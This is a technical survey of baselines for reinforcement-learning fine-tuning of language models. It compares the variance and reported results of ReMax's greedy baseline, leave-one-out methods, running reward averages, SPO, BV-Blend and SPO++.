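The prompt and the current weights determine the greedy response, so its reward does not depend on which response the policy samples. Subtracting that reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the policy samples the greedy response itself, the advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update, but the average over all possible samples is still correct.

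The argument fails under some implementation choices. In their Llama-2 experiments, Li and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, so at each position the policy chose only among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If the loss uses log-probabilities from the full distribution, the score vectors of these truncated samples do not average to zero, and the baseline shifts the expected gradient. The shift disappears only if the code applies the same truncation to the log-probabilities.

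Length normalisation causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues mention normalising the log-likelihood across tokens as a way to stabilise ReMax. Dividing by a fixed number would only rescale the gradient. Dividing by the response's own length $|y|$ makes the baseline's contribution

$$-\,r(x,\hat y)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=-\,r(x,\hat y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\Big],$$

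which is generally not zero. The update then also rewards the policy for making its better-than-greedy responses short and its worse-than-greedy responses long.

When the gradient estimate is unbiased, convergence follows from standard results on stochastic gradient methods. Li and colleagues prove that ReMax approaches a point where the expected gradient is zero if the learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$ over steps $k$. The proof needs only an unbiased estimate of bounded size, so it is no reason to prefer the greedy baseline to another valid one. Neither is their general variance bound, which is four times the bound that the same argument gives for plain REINFORCE, because rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$ can give advantages as large as $2r_{\max}$.

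### The variance theorem and its assumption about rewards

ReMax has been proved to reduce variance only for the two-token softmax policy. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy baseline gives lower variance than no baseline if the higher-reward token has probability $p\le0.5$, and in some cases also for larger $p$. They leave longer responses to future work.

The theorem also assumes, "without loss of generality", that the rewards are positive. This assumption does restrict the result, as the formulas for the two-token case show. The best baseline there weights each reward by the other token's probability,

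$$b^*=(1-p)\,r_1+p\,r_2,$$

and any baseline $b$ has gradient variance $2p(1-p)(b-b^*)^2$. When $p<0.5$ the greedy token is the worse one, so the greedy baseline is $r_2$, at a distance of $(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$ from $b^*$. When $p>0.5$ the greedy baseline is $r_1$, and the distance is $p(r_1-r_2)$. In both cases

$$\mathcal V_{\text{greedy}}=2p(1-p)\,\max(p,1-p)^2\,(r_1-r_2)^2,\qquad \mathcal V_{\text{none}}=2p(1-p)\,(b^*)^2.$$

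The variance with the greedy baseline depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Adding a constant does change the variance with no baseline, because $b^*$ moves by the same amount. Requiring positive rewards therefore makes plain REINFORCE noisier in the comparison.

The table applies these formulas to three pairs of rewards that differ only by a constant.

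| Rewards (better, worse) | No baseline, p = 0.2 | Greedy baseline, p = 0.2 | No baseline, p = 0.9 | Greedy baseline, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | 37.3 | 0.2048 | 18.4 | 0.1458 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.2048 | 0.2048 | 0.0018 | 0.1458 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.0128 | 0.2048 | 0.1458 | 0.1458 |

With rewards of 11 and 10, the greedy baseline removes more than 99% of the variance at both $p=0.2$ and $p=0.9$. With rewards of 1 and 0, it makes no difference at $p=0.2$, because the greedy reward is 0, but it multiplies the variance by 81 at $p=0.9$. With rewards of 0 and −1, it multiplies the variance by 16 at $p=0.2$, although this probability is in the range where, according to the theorem, the baseline should reduce variance.

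For positive rewards and $p>0.5$, the greedy baseline helps only if

$$p<\frac12+\frac{r_2}{2(r_1-r_2)}.$$

This condition is from the appendix of the ICML version. The main text has $r_1$ in the numerator instead of $r_2$, which puts the threshold above 1 for any positive rewards, so the baseline would always help. That cannot be right, and it contradicts the paper's remark that ReMax may increase the variance in the worst case.

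Li and colleagues offer two defences of this worst case. One is that the expected reward has the same weakness, because with positive rewards it stops reducing the variance once $p$ passes $\tfrac23+\tfrac{r_2}{3(r_1-r_2)}$. This is true, but its limit is higher than the greedy reward's. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward reduces the variance up to $p=2/3$, while the greedy reward doesn't reduce it at any $p$.

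The other defence is that extra noise late in training may help by slowing a policy that might otherwise overfit an imperfect reward model. This seems weak to me, because a KL penalty or early stopping limits overfitting in a controlled way. There is also less reason to hold the policy back when the reward is an automatic check of correctness.

The theorem does explain why ReMax suited the reward models of 2023. Their scores have no natural zero, and the typical score differs from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 in a single batch while training Llama-2-7B. They note that an open-ended request for a short story and a question about the capital of New Zealand have different reward distributions. If every response to one prompt scores around −10 and every response to another scores around 5, plain REINFORCE multiplies its gradients by those large numbers.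 Subtracting the greedy response's reward removes most of the offset on each prompt, even if that response is somewhat better or worse than average.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

An automatic check of correctness has no such offset to remove. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The greedy baseline is either 1 or 0, depending on whether the greedy response is correct, so it can never equal the expected reward unless $p$ itself is 0 or 1. If the greedy response fails, the baseline is 0 and the advantage is just the reward. If it succeeds, a correct sample has advantage 0 and a wrong one has advantage −1. The mean squared advantage is therefore

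$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\begin{cases}p & \text{if the greedy response fails},\\ 1-p & \text{if the greedy response succeeds}.\end{cases}$$

Without a baseline, the noise is $p$ whether the greedy response succeeds or fails. A failed greedy response therefore leaves the noise unchanged, while a successful one reduces it if $p$ is above one half and increases it if $p$ is below one half.

In the running example, the policy succeeds on prompt A with probability 0.9 and on prompt B with probability 0.2. The mean squared advantage is 0.55 without a baseline and 0.125 with the true expected rewards as baselines. With the greedy baseline, it can take four different values.

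| Greedy response to A | Greedy response to B | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.15 |
| Right | Right | 0.45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.55 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.85 |

The greedy baseline does best, coming close to the true means, when each greedy response has the more common outcome among samples for that prompt. If the greedy response to B is also correct, the mean squared advantage triples from 0.15 to 0.45, because four in five of B's samples then score one point below the baseline.

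The squared advantage is always 0 or 1 here, so its mean is also the fraction of samples that contribute to the gradient. A sample contributes only if its outcome differs from the greedy outcome. In the best case, 85% of samples contribute nothing, and the policy learns about A only from failures and about B only from successes. The expected gradient is still correct because the rare samples that contribute get enough weight to make up for the rest.

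In long responses, greedy decoding can easily succeed on a prompt where most samples fail. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, the most probable token at each step is the right one with probability 0.97, and any error ruins the answer. Greedy decoding makes no errors, so its reward is 1. A sampled response gets through all 50 steps with probability $0.97^{50}\approx0.22$, which is also the expected reward. The most common reward in this example is 0, although Li and colleagues describe the greedy reward as the mode of the reward distribution.

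### How far greedy accuracy can be from average accuracy

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) measured the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy while training the OLMo-2 1B base model on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. The training used GRPO, so the experiment did not test ReMax. Before the first update, greedy decoding solved 42.3% of the problems and sampling at temperature 1 solved 21.4%. The gap narrowed over 200 steps but never closed. In one of the two runs, final accuracy was 53.6% with greedy decoding and 50.3% with sampling.

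These two percentages are enough to limit how much noise a greedy baseline could have removed at the start. For 0-or-1 rewards $r$ and $b$, the squared difference $(r-b)^2$ equals $r+b-2rb$. Averaged over problems and samples, this is

$$0.214+0.423-2\,P(\text{both correct}).$$

The probability that the sampled and greedy responses are both correct is at most the probability that the sampled one is correct, which is 0.214. The mean squared advantage is therefore at least 0.209, compared with 0.214 without a baseline, so the greedy baseline would have reduced it by at most about 2%.

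The best case requires every sampled success to come from a problem that greedy decoding also solves. If a quarter of the successes came from problems it fails, the mean squared advantage would be about 0.32, roughly 50% higher than with no baseline. Rennie and colleagues saw the same thing in their first epoch, when samples from the caption model mostly scored below its greedy output.

A small base model sampled at full temperature is a hard case for the greedy baseline, because its probability is spread over many tokens. As training concentrates the probability, samples become more like the greedy response. In Hou's standard run, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how spread out it is, fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 within 120 steps. A greedy baseline would probably have worked much better by then. Overall accuracy isn't enough to confirm this, because the noise depends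 on whether the greedy and sampled answers agree on each problem.

### Early results on chat models

The first experiments with ReMax used reward models. Li and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the failed run with plain REINFORCE, the gradient norm rose rapidly. When they added the greedy baseline, the norm stayed much lower and the reward improved. On Llama-2-7B, plain REINFORCE did not diverge, but its reward was lower than ReMax's and its gradient norm varied more.

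Li and colleagues used the gradient norm as an indirect measure of variance because storing many separate gradients takes too much memory. The norm also depends on the true gradient, and the two runs visit different policies after the first few steps, so comparing their norms cannot show how much variance the baseline removes at a given policy. The difference in reward is better evidence that the baseline mattered.

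The 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper report different comparisons with PPO. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 compared the responses of differently trained copies of Llama-2-7B with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the AlpacaEval set of instructions. The win rates were:

- 15.3% for the model before preference training
- 24.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones
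- 34.8% after PPO
- 43.2% after ReMax

Length may explain part of ReMax's eight-point lead over PPO, since language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. In all five sets of sample answers printed in the paper, ReMax's answer is longer than PPO's. For example, when asked when hip hop was invented, the PPO model gave only a decade, while the ReMax model wrote a paragraph. PPO and ReMax optimize the same reward, so the baseline gives no reason to expect longer or better responses.

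In the ICML version, GPT-4 compared each model with the supervised model that training started from. ReMax won 81.4% of the comparisons, PPO 78.3% and DPO 68.3%. Running ReMax on the DPO model gave a win rate of 84.7%. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 3.1-point difference between ReMax and PPO could easily be due to chance. The two methods also reach comparable rewards in the training curves. These win rates can't be compared with those from 2023, because the opponent is different.

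The ICML version adds a second experiment, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions well. Li and colleagues trained it with ReMax against a 13-billion-parameter reward model, using three sources of prompts and three amounts of data. The best of the nine runs used 20,000 prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 92.78% to 94.78%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation marked out of 10, from 7.516 to 7.739. With 40,000 prompts from the same source, the scores were only 92.80% and 7.534, which Li and colleagues attribute to over-optimising the reward model.

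The best run, from the Mistral experiment, set a record at the time among open models of its size. This result is weak evidence about the greedy baseline because the experiment used one random seed and had no PPO run for comparison.

Researchers still use ReMax as a point of comparison. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on long-horizon reasoning, includes ReMax runs on reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model generates responses of up to 8,192 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.6, which brings them closer to the greedy response than a temperature of 1 would.

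### A second sample instead of the greedy response

ReMax generates two responses per prompt and learns from one of them. The policy could instead sample both and use each as the baseline for the other, which is the leave-one-out method with a group of two. With rewards $r_1,r_2$ and score vectors $s_1,s_2$, the estimate for the prompt is

$$\tfrac12\big[(r_1-r_2)s_1+(r_2-r_1)s_2\big]=\tfrac12\,(r_1-r_2)(s_1-s_2).$$

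To compare the noise, treat the score vectors as independent of the rewards. (Taken literally, this would make the true gradient zero, so it is only an approximation for the noise.) The average of $(r_1-r_2)^2$ is $2\operatorname{Var}(r)$, and the average of $\|s_1-s_2\|^2$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$. The expected squared length of the estimate is then

$$\tfrac14\cdot2\operatorname{Var}(r)\cdot2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2=\operatorname{Var}(r)\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2.$$

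This is the variance a single sample would give with the true expected reward as its baseline. Each advantage has twice the variance, but averaging two gradient terms halves it. The variance for ReMax is $\big[\operatorname{Var}(r)+(r(x,\hat y)-\mu)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$, where $\mu$ is the expected reward, so under this approximation it is never lower.

For 0-or-1 rewards, leave-one-out gives $p(1-p)$, while ReMax gives $p$ or $1-p$. In the running example, leave-one-out gives 0.125 regardless of the greedy responses, while ReMax gives between 0.15 and 0.85 depending on them.

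Leave-one-out does cost more per prompt, because it has to backpropagate through both responses. For a comparison with equal numbers of gradient terms, suppose both methods sample $K$ responses per prompt, and ReMax generates one greedy response in addition. The factors in front of $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ are then

$$\text{leave-one-out: }\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{K-1},\qquad \text{greedy: }\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)+(r(x,\hat y)-\mu)^2}{K}.$$

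The greedy baseline is better than leave-one-out when its distance from $\mu$ is less than the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{K-1}$. The two baselines match when that distance is one standard deviation at $K=2$, or half a standard deviation at $K=5$.

Several years before ReMax, *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) made this comparison on image captions at $K=5$. One set of models used the greedy caption's score as the baseline for all five samples. The other used, for each sample, the average score of the remaining four, which Luo credits to Mnih and Rezende. The average gave a higher CIDEr score on all four architectures, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The largest gain, from 126.6 to 129.6, was on a Transformer, the kind of network that language models use.

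In another test, five pretrained models were each trained further with both baselines. The average baseline scored higher than the greedy baseline for all five, but by only 0.6 points overall (127.9 against 127.3). It was also slightly faster because it did not need the extra greedy caption.

Luo also measured gradient variance directly. After each epoch, Luo ran the saved model through the training set without updating it, computed the variance of each weight's gradient across batches, and averaged over all weights. This average variance was always lower with the average of the other samples as the baseline than with the greedy baseline.

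A last experiment replaced the greedy caption with one separately sampled caption. This scored slightly lower than the greedy baseline on CIDEr (122.1 against 122.7) but slightly higher on some other caption metrics. The result does not conflict with the one for leave-one-out at $K=2$, because here the extra caption served only as a baseline and the model did not learn from it, so its noise stayed in the estimate. Luo's explanation is that a single sample is too noisy an estimate of the expected reward, whereas the greedy score may be biased but is more stable.

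## Running averages of past rewards

A running average takes almost no extra computation because it reuses rewards from earlier training steps, whereas ReMax generates an extra greedy response to every prompt to get its baseline, and group methods need several samples of the same prompt. The baseline can be a single average over all prompts or a separate average for each prompt, and the two behave very differently. A per-prompt average can come close to that prompt's expected reward if training returns to the prompt often enough.

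### One average for all prompts

The single average is the older idea. Ahmadian and colleagues, who trace it to Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), write it as

$$b_{\text{MA}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}R(x^s,y^s),$$

where $S$ is the number of training steps so far and $R(x^s,y^s)$ is the reward at step $s$, after any KL penalty. Earlier rewards are independent of the next response, so the baseline is valid. If the code includes the current reward too, that reward makes up only $1/S$ of the average and soon hardly matters.

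In the running example, with success rates of 0.9 on prompt A and 0.2 on prompt B, the average settles at 0.55. The mean squared advantage is then

$$\tfrac12\big[0.09+(0.9-0.55)^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[0.16+(0.2-0.55)^2\big]=0.125+0.1225=0.2475.$$

This is less than half of the 0.55 that plain REINFORCE gives, but almost twice the 0.125 that the true mean for each prompt would give. The extra 0.1225 comes entirely from using the same average for an easy prompt, A, and a hard one, B. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.45 on either prompt, even though correct answers are common on A and rare on B. The single average still beats the greedy baseline in three of the four cases worked out for ReMax. It loses only when the greedy response is right on A and wrong on B.

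In the earlier reward-model example, with scores around −10 on one prompt and 5 on another, the average is −2.5. Every advantage is then close to −7.5 or 7.5, however good the response is for its prompt.

A smaller problem is that the formula weights all past rewards equally. If rewards rise steadily during training, their mean trails the current level by half the total rise. An exponential average mostly fixes this by giving recent rewards more weight. Each training step adds hundreds of rewards, so the average can discount old ones quickly without becoming noisy. No choice of weights makes the average account for the difference in rewards between easy and hard prompts.

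### The 2024 win rates against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues used the single average in experiments on summarising forum posts and on dialogue. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
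| REINFORCE | One moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| "Vanilla PG" | Learned critic, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Learned critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| RLOO, two responses | Reward of the other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |

The paper's headline claim that the most basic policy gradient beats PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% refers to the "Vanilla PG" runs, which use a learned baseline rather than a running average. In the table, those runs lead PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 points. REINFORCE with the running average led PPO by 3.1 to 23.3 points.

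Chance could explain the smallest lead, 3.1 points, because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 test prompts. The largest lead, 23.3 points, is from the Llama runs, where PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and REINFORCE's averaged 47.2. GPT-4 was judging helpfulness, so much of that gap probably comes from a PPO run that had drifted into very short answers.

The comparison between REINFORCE and "Vanilla PG" is more useful. REINFORCE with a single baseline shared by all prompts did about as well as Vanilla PG with a trained critic, although the Vanilla PG runs also weighted each token separately. RLOO, which uses a different baseline for each prompt, scored a further 3.5 to 9.7 points higher, but it also trained on two responses per prompt.

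### A separate average for each prompt

Now keep a value $b$ for every prompt. After the $n$-th visit to a prompt, move its value a fraction $h$ of the way towards the new reward:

$$b_{n+1}=b_n+h\,(r_n-b_n),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad b_n=h\sum_{k\ge0}(1-h)^k\,r_{n-1-k}.$$

The step size $h$ controls two errors that pull in opposite directions. The first is noise. If rewards on different visits are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the average is

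$$\operatorname{Var}(b)=h^2\operatorname{Var}(r)\sum_{k\ge0}(1-h)^{2k}=\frac{h}{2-h}\operatorname{Var}(r).$$

The other error is lag. The reward with weight $h(1-h)^k$ is $k+1$ visits old, and the average age under these weights is $1/h$ visits. If the success rate rises by $d$ per visit, the baseline therefore sits $d/h$ below the current rate. Noise and lag both add to the mean squared advantage:

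$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(r)+\frac{h}{2-h}\operatorname{Var}(r)+\Big(\frac dh\Big)^2.$$

With $h=0.1$ and $d=0.01$, noise adds $0.1/1.9$, or about 5%, of the reward's variance. The baseline is also 0.1 too low, which adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The table gives the average over prompts A and B for this and other step sizes, assuming the reward's variance stays constant as the success rate changes.

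| Step size h | Added by noise | Added by lag | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0032 | 0.0400 | 0.168 |
| 0.10 | 0.0066 | 0.0100 | 0.142 |
| 0.14 | 0.0094 | 0.0051 | 0.140 |
| 0.30 | 0.0221 | 0.0011 | 0.148 |
| 1.00 | 0.1250 | 0.0001 | 0.250 |

Over a wide range of step sizes, the result is much closer to the ideal 0.125 than to the single average's 0.2475. At $h=1$, the baseline is just the last reward on that prompt, and it no longer improves on the single average.

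For small $h$, the best step size is roughly $(4d^2/\operatorname{Var}(r))^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the gain per visit to a prompt. If its success rate rises by 0.01 per training step and the prompt comes up every ten steps, $d$ is 0.1. The best step size grows with $d$, so the average should drop old rewards faster while the policy is improving fast.

### Why the old value goes into the advantage

The code has to subtract $b_n$, the value from before the update, because $b_{n+1}$ contains the reward of the response under judgement. The effect of getting this wrong is easy to compute:

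$$r_n-b_{n+1}=(1-h)\,(r_n-b_n).$$

With a fixed $h$, this is a harmless rescaling, as with the group mean. The mistake is harmful when the step size differs between prompts. A plain average has a step size of 1 on a prompt's first visit, ½ on the second and ⅓ on the third, so a new prompt would contribute nothing and one seen many times would count almost in full. The expected update would then give more weight to prompts that had come up more often.

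### Prompts that come up once or rarely

A per-prompt average has no past rewards to use the first time a prompt appears, so the baseline is a starting value chosen by the programmer. Starting at 0 is equivalent to using no baseline, and starting at the overall average reward is equivalent to using a single average for all prompts. If training passes over the data only once, the baseline for every prompt is its starting value.

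A second pass over the data does little to make per-prompt averages useful. Ahmadian and colleagues trained their Llama models for two passes, so in the second pass each prompt's average would have rested on a single earlier reward. Using one old reward as the baseline at least doubles the mean squared advantage compared with using the true mean, and the policy may have changed during the full pass since that reward was recorded.

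Sampling some responses in advance gives a better starting value but takes extra compute. With eight preliminary responses, the variance of the starting value is one eighth of the reward's variance. The extra sampling is worthwhile only if the prompt comes up many times later in training. If it comes up only once, RLOO would make better use of the eight responses, because it would also train on them.

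### Single-stream Policy Optimization

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, built a complete training method, SPO, around a per-prompt average. "Single-stream" means that the policy samples one response per prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, SPO describes the success rate on each prompt with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, work as running counts of successes and failures. The baseline is the distribution's mean, $\hat v=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After each response,

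$$\alpha\leftarrow\rho\,\alpha+r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\rho\,\beta+(1-r),$$

where $\rho$ is below 1, so older outcomes count for less. If $N$ is the value of $\alpha+\beta$ before the update, $\hat v$ moves a fraction $1/(\rho N+1)$ of the way towards the new reward. The tracker is therefore an exponential average with a variable step size. When $\rho$ is constant, $N$ settles at $1/(1-\rho)$ and the step size at $1-\rho$. For rewards other than 0 and 1, Xu and Ding apply the same averaging step directly to $\hat v$.

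SPO ties $\rho$ to how far the policy has moved:

$$\rho=2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered this prompt, and $D_{\text{half}}$ is a setting. Xu and Ding keep $\rho$ between 0.875 and 0.96, which corresponds to step sizes of 0.125 and 0.04, or a memory of about 8 to 25 outcomes. By the formulas above, noise then adds 2% to 7% of the reward's variance, and the baseline trails by 8 to 25 times the gain per visit. The adaptive range is narrow. The formula reaches the upper limit when $D$ falls to about 6% of $D_{\text{half}}$ and the lower limit when it rises to about 19%, and beyond those points $\rho$ is fixed.

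Before training starts, the initial policy answers every prompt eight times. The average of the eight rewards becomes the starting value of $\hat v$ and counts as eight outcomes ($\alpha+\beta=8$). Prompt B has a success rate of 0.2, so all eight attempts fail with probability $0.8^8\approx0.17$. In that case $\hat v$ starts at 0 and stays there until the first success.

In each training step, SPO draws a batch of prompts and samples one response to each. It subtracts the old $\hat v$ from the reward to get the advantage, then updates the tracker. It normalises the advantages across the batch and uses them in PPO's clipped objective, with the same advantage for every token in a response.

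SPO does not draw prompts evenly. The chance of drawing a prompt is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\hat v\,(1-\hat v)}+0.05.$$

The square root is the estimated standard deviation of the reward, so prompts with a success rate near one half are drawn most often. With accurate trackers, A has weight 0.35 and B has weight 0.45, so B makes up 56% of draws. A prompt that the policy seems to always solve or always fail keeps a weight of 0.05, one eleventh of the maximum.

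This sampling rule changes the objective. The baseline stays valid on each prompt, but the expected update now follows an average reward weighted toward prompts of medium difficulty. The rule also leaves long gaps between visits to the easiest and hardest prompts, so their stored averages are the most likely to go out of date.

### How SPO compared with GRPO

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with access to a Python interpreter. SPO and GRPO each used 2,048 responses per step. SPO sampled one response to each of 2,048 prompts, and GRPO sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts.

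SPO's baseline cut the variance of the advantages by nearly 50% compared with raw rewards. This figure doesn't measure the reduction in gradient variance, which also depends on the length of the score vectors. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the variance unchanged, so the comparison is in effect with a single average baseline for all prompts. In the example with A and B, perfect per-prompt means also cut this variance by about half, from 0.2475 to 0.125.

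For GRPO, Xu and Ding separated out the groups whose eight responses all earned the same reward. These groups produce no gradient, and their share of the samples rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during training. In the remaining groups, the advantages varied even more than SPO's raw rewards. That comparison puts GRPO at a disadvantage because it leaves out the groups in which the mean equals every reward, and keeps more of the prompts with success rates near 50%, where rewards vary most.

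The two baselines should be about equally accurate. Under the approximation used to compare ReMax with leave-one-out, which ignores any link between rewards and score vectors, a leave-one-out baseline with eight responses multiplies the noise per response by 8/7, or 1.14. A tracker with a step size of 0.125 multiplies it by 1.07. In the running example, the tracker's lag raises this factor to about 1.12 if the success rate gains 0.01 per visit. SPO's larger statistical benefit probably comes from covering eight times as many prompts with the same number of responses, which reduces the noise from sampling prompts.

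The table gives final accuracy in per cent. "Majority" is the accuracy of the most common answer among 32 responses (maj@32), and "average" is the mean accuracy over 32 responses (avg@32).

| Benchmark | Majority, GRPO | Majority, SPO | Average, GRPO | Average, SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| BeyondAIME | 45.6 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
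| BRUMO 2025 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 47.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Mean | 60.4 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 56.0 |

Training maximises the accuracy of a single response, and the methods score about the same on that measure. SPO has higher majority-vote accuracy on all five benchmarks. Its largest lead, 7.3 points on BRUMO, is about two of that contest's 30 problems. Xu and Ding interpret the pattern as a sign that SPO learns more repeatable solutions. The runs differ in prompt sampling and advantage scaling as well as in the baseline, so the result does not isolate the baseline's effect.

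Three smaller ablations come closer to doing that. They used batches of 256 responses and measured accuracy on AIME 2025:

- Without the tracker, accuracy fell sharply. This run kept batch normalisation, which already subtracts the average reward over the batch, so it is a direct comparison between a baseline for each prompt and one number for all of them.
- Without the eight preliminary responses, accuracy dipped early, then recovered, but ended lower than in the full method.
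- A fixed baseline did worse than the tracker. It came from A\*-PO, a method that estimates the best achievable value of each prompt before training, using the reference policy, and never revises it. Xu and Ding suggest that such estimates go out of date as the model learns to use its tools.

The ablations don't test whether tying $\rho$ to the KL divergence works better than a constant, or how much the prioritised sampling contributes.

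### The simulated speed-up

A group baseline can't be computed until every response in the group has finished. This matters most for agents, whose tasks can involve many rounds of tool use and take very different amounts of time. In one simulated group, most attempts took under 133 seconds and the slowest took 508 seconds.

Xu and Ding report that dropping groups makes data collection 4.35 times faster, based on a simulation of completion times rather than a training run. In the simulation, both methods start 48 attempts and need 24. The group method runs six groups of eight and keeps the first three groups to finish, which takes 486 seconds. The single-stream method keeps the first 24 attempts to finish, which takes 112 seconds.

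The faster method is faster because it leaves out slow attempts, which biases training in a way the simulation doesn't measure. Score vectors average to zero over all the responses the policy might write, but not over only those that finish quickly. If a batch includes only the first responses to finish, subtracting a baseline changes the expected gradient, and training includes too few long attempts. Letting the slow attempts finish and using them in a later step would avoid most of this bias, but those responses would then come from an older policy.

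### BV-Blend: pooling similar prompts

A method can get around the shortage of visits by sharing history between prompts. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, group prompts into clusters of similar meaning before training and keep a running mean and variance of the reward for each cluster. They still sample eight responses per prompt, and their baseline is a mixture of the cluster's mean $\mu_{\text{hist}}$ and the group's own mean $\bar r$:

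$$b=w\,\mu_{\text{hist}}+(1-w)\,\bar r,\qquad w=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\sigma_{\text{hist}}}{T\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{hist}}$ is the cluster's standard deviation, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of rewards behind it, and $T$ is a hyperparameter. The fraction in the exponent is the standard error of the cluster mean divided by $T$, so the history gets more weight when its mean is more certain. A cluster with no history gets $w=0$. BV-Blend mixes the two variances in the same proportions and divides the advantage by the square root of the result.

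This design is meant for groups whose responses all earn the same reward. If all eight responses fail, GRPO's advantages are zero, while BV-Blend's are $-\sqrt w\,\mu_{\text{hist}}/\sigma_{\text{hist}}$. With $w=0.64$ and a cluster success rate of 0.2, each response's advantage is −0.4.

This recovers useful information only if the policy has some chance of success on the prompt, in which case making eight sampled failures less probable is ordinary REINFORCE. If the policy has no chance, the true gradient is zero and the negative advantages only add noise. They can also push probability towards responses that the policy hasn't sampled, which fits the higher entropy that Chang and colleagues saw in training.

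On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BV-Blend averaged 51.7 over six mathematics scores, against 45.5 for GRPO in the same set-up. This gain depended on the weighting. With $w$ fixed at one half, the average fell to 43.7, below GRPO. Weights based only on the number of rewards gave 49.7, and weights based only on their spread gave 49.1. On three other models, BV-Blend led the best competing method by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

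As Chang and colleagues write the update, the newest batch gets a weight of 0.9, so a cluster's mean in these runs is mostly the average reward from the last batch that contained prompts from that cluster. The results are therefore better evidence for pooling similar prompts than for averaging over many past batches. Chang and colleagues do not claim that the estimate is unbiased, since it divides by a scale that depends on the sampled rewards.

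### SPO++: weighting by tokens and by policy version

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, kept SPO's single response per prompt and changed two details. One concerns the centring of advantages over the batch. SPO subtracts the plain average advantage, in which every response counts once. The loss then averages over tokens, so a response of $L_i$ tokens counts $L_i$ times. SPO++ subtracts the token-weighted average instead,

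$$\mu_{\text{tok}}=\frac{\sum_i L_iA_i}{\sum_i L_i},$$

and weights the standard deviation in the same way.

Suppose a batch holds one success of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of 0.5 and one failure of 3,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.5. The average over responses is zero, but the average over tokens is −0.25, so the long failure dominates the loss. Subtracting −0.25 from both advantages gives 0.75 and −0.25, which sum to zero over the 4,000 tokens.

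The length-weighted baseline of Hao and colleagues gives the same advantages for rewards of 1 and 0 at those lengths. Their variance argument may justify the change better than the cancellation does, since a valid baseline need not make the advantages cancel. Token weighting introduces a bias because a response's own length affects the baseline subtracted from its reward, but this bias should be small with 128 responses per batch.

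The other change is to the tracker. When responses finish out of order, SPO treats the latest arrival as the newest evidence, even if an older policy generated it. SPO++ instead gives an outcome from $k$ policy versions ago a weight of $0.875^k$, regardless of when it arrives. It also sets the baseline for a response when the request is sent.

Ruan and colleagues compared the two methods on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and on mathematics with Python. They used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Their main measure was the average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners:

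| Task and model | SPO | SPO++ | Lead at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 0.8B | 0.532 | 0.722 | 7.9 points |
| ALFWorld, 2B | 0.522 | 0.681 | 4.9 points |
| Mathematics, 0.8B | 0.217 | 0.242 | 5.0 points |

The leads at the end of training are about as large as their variation between runs. They are also measured by reward on the training tasks, so they show faster learning but not better performance on new problems.

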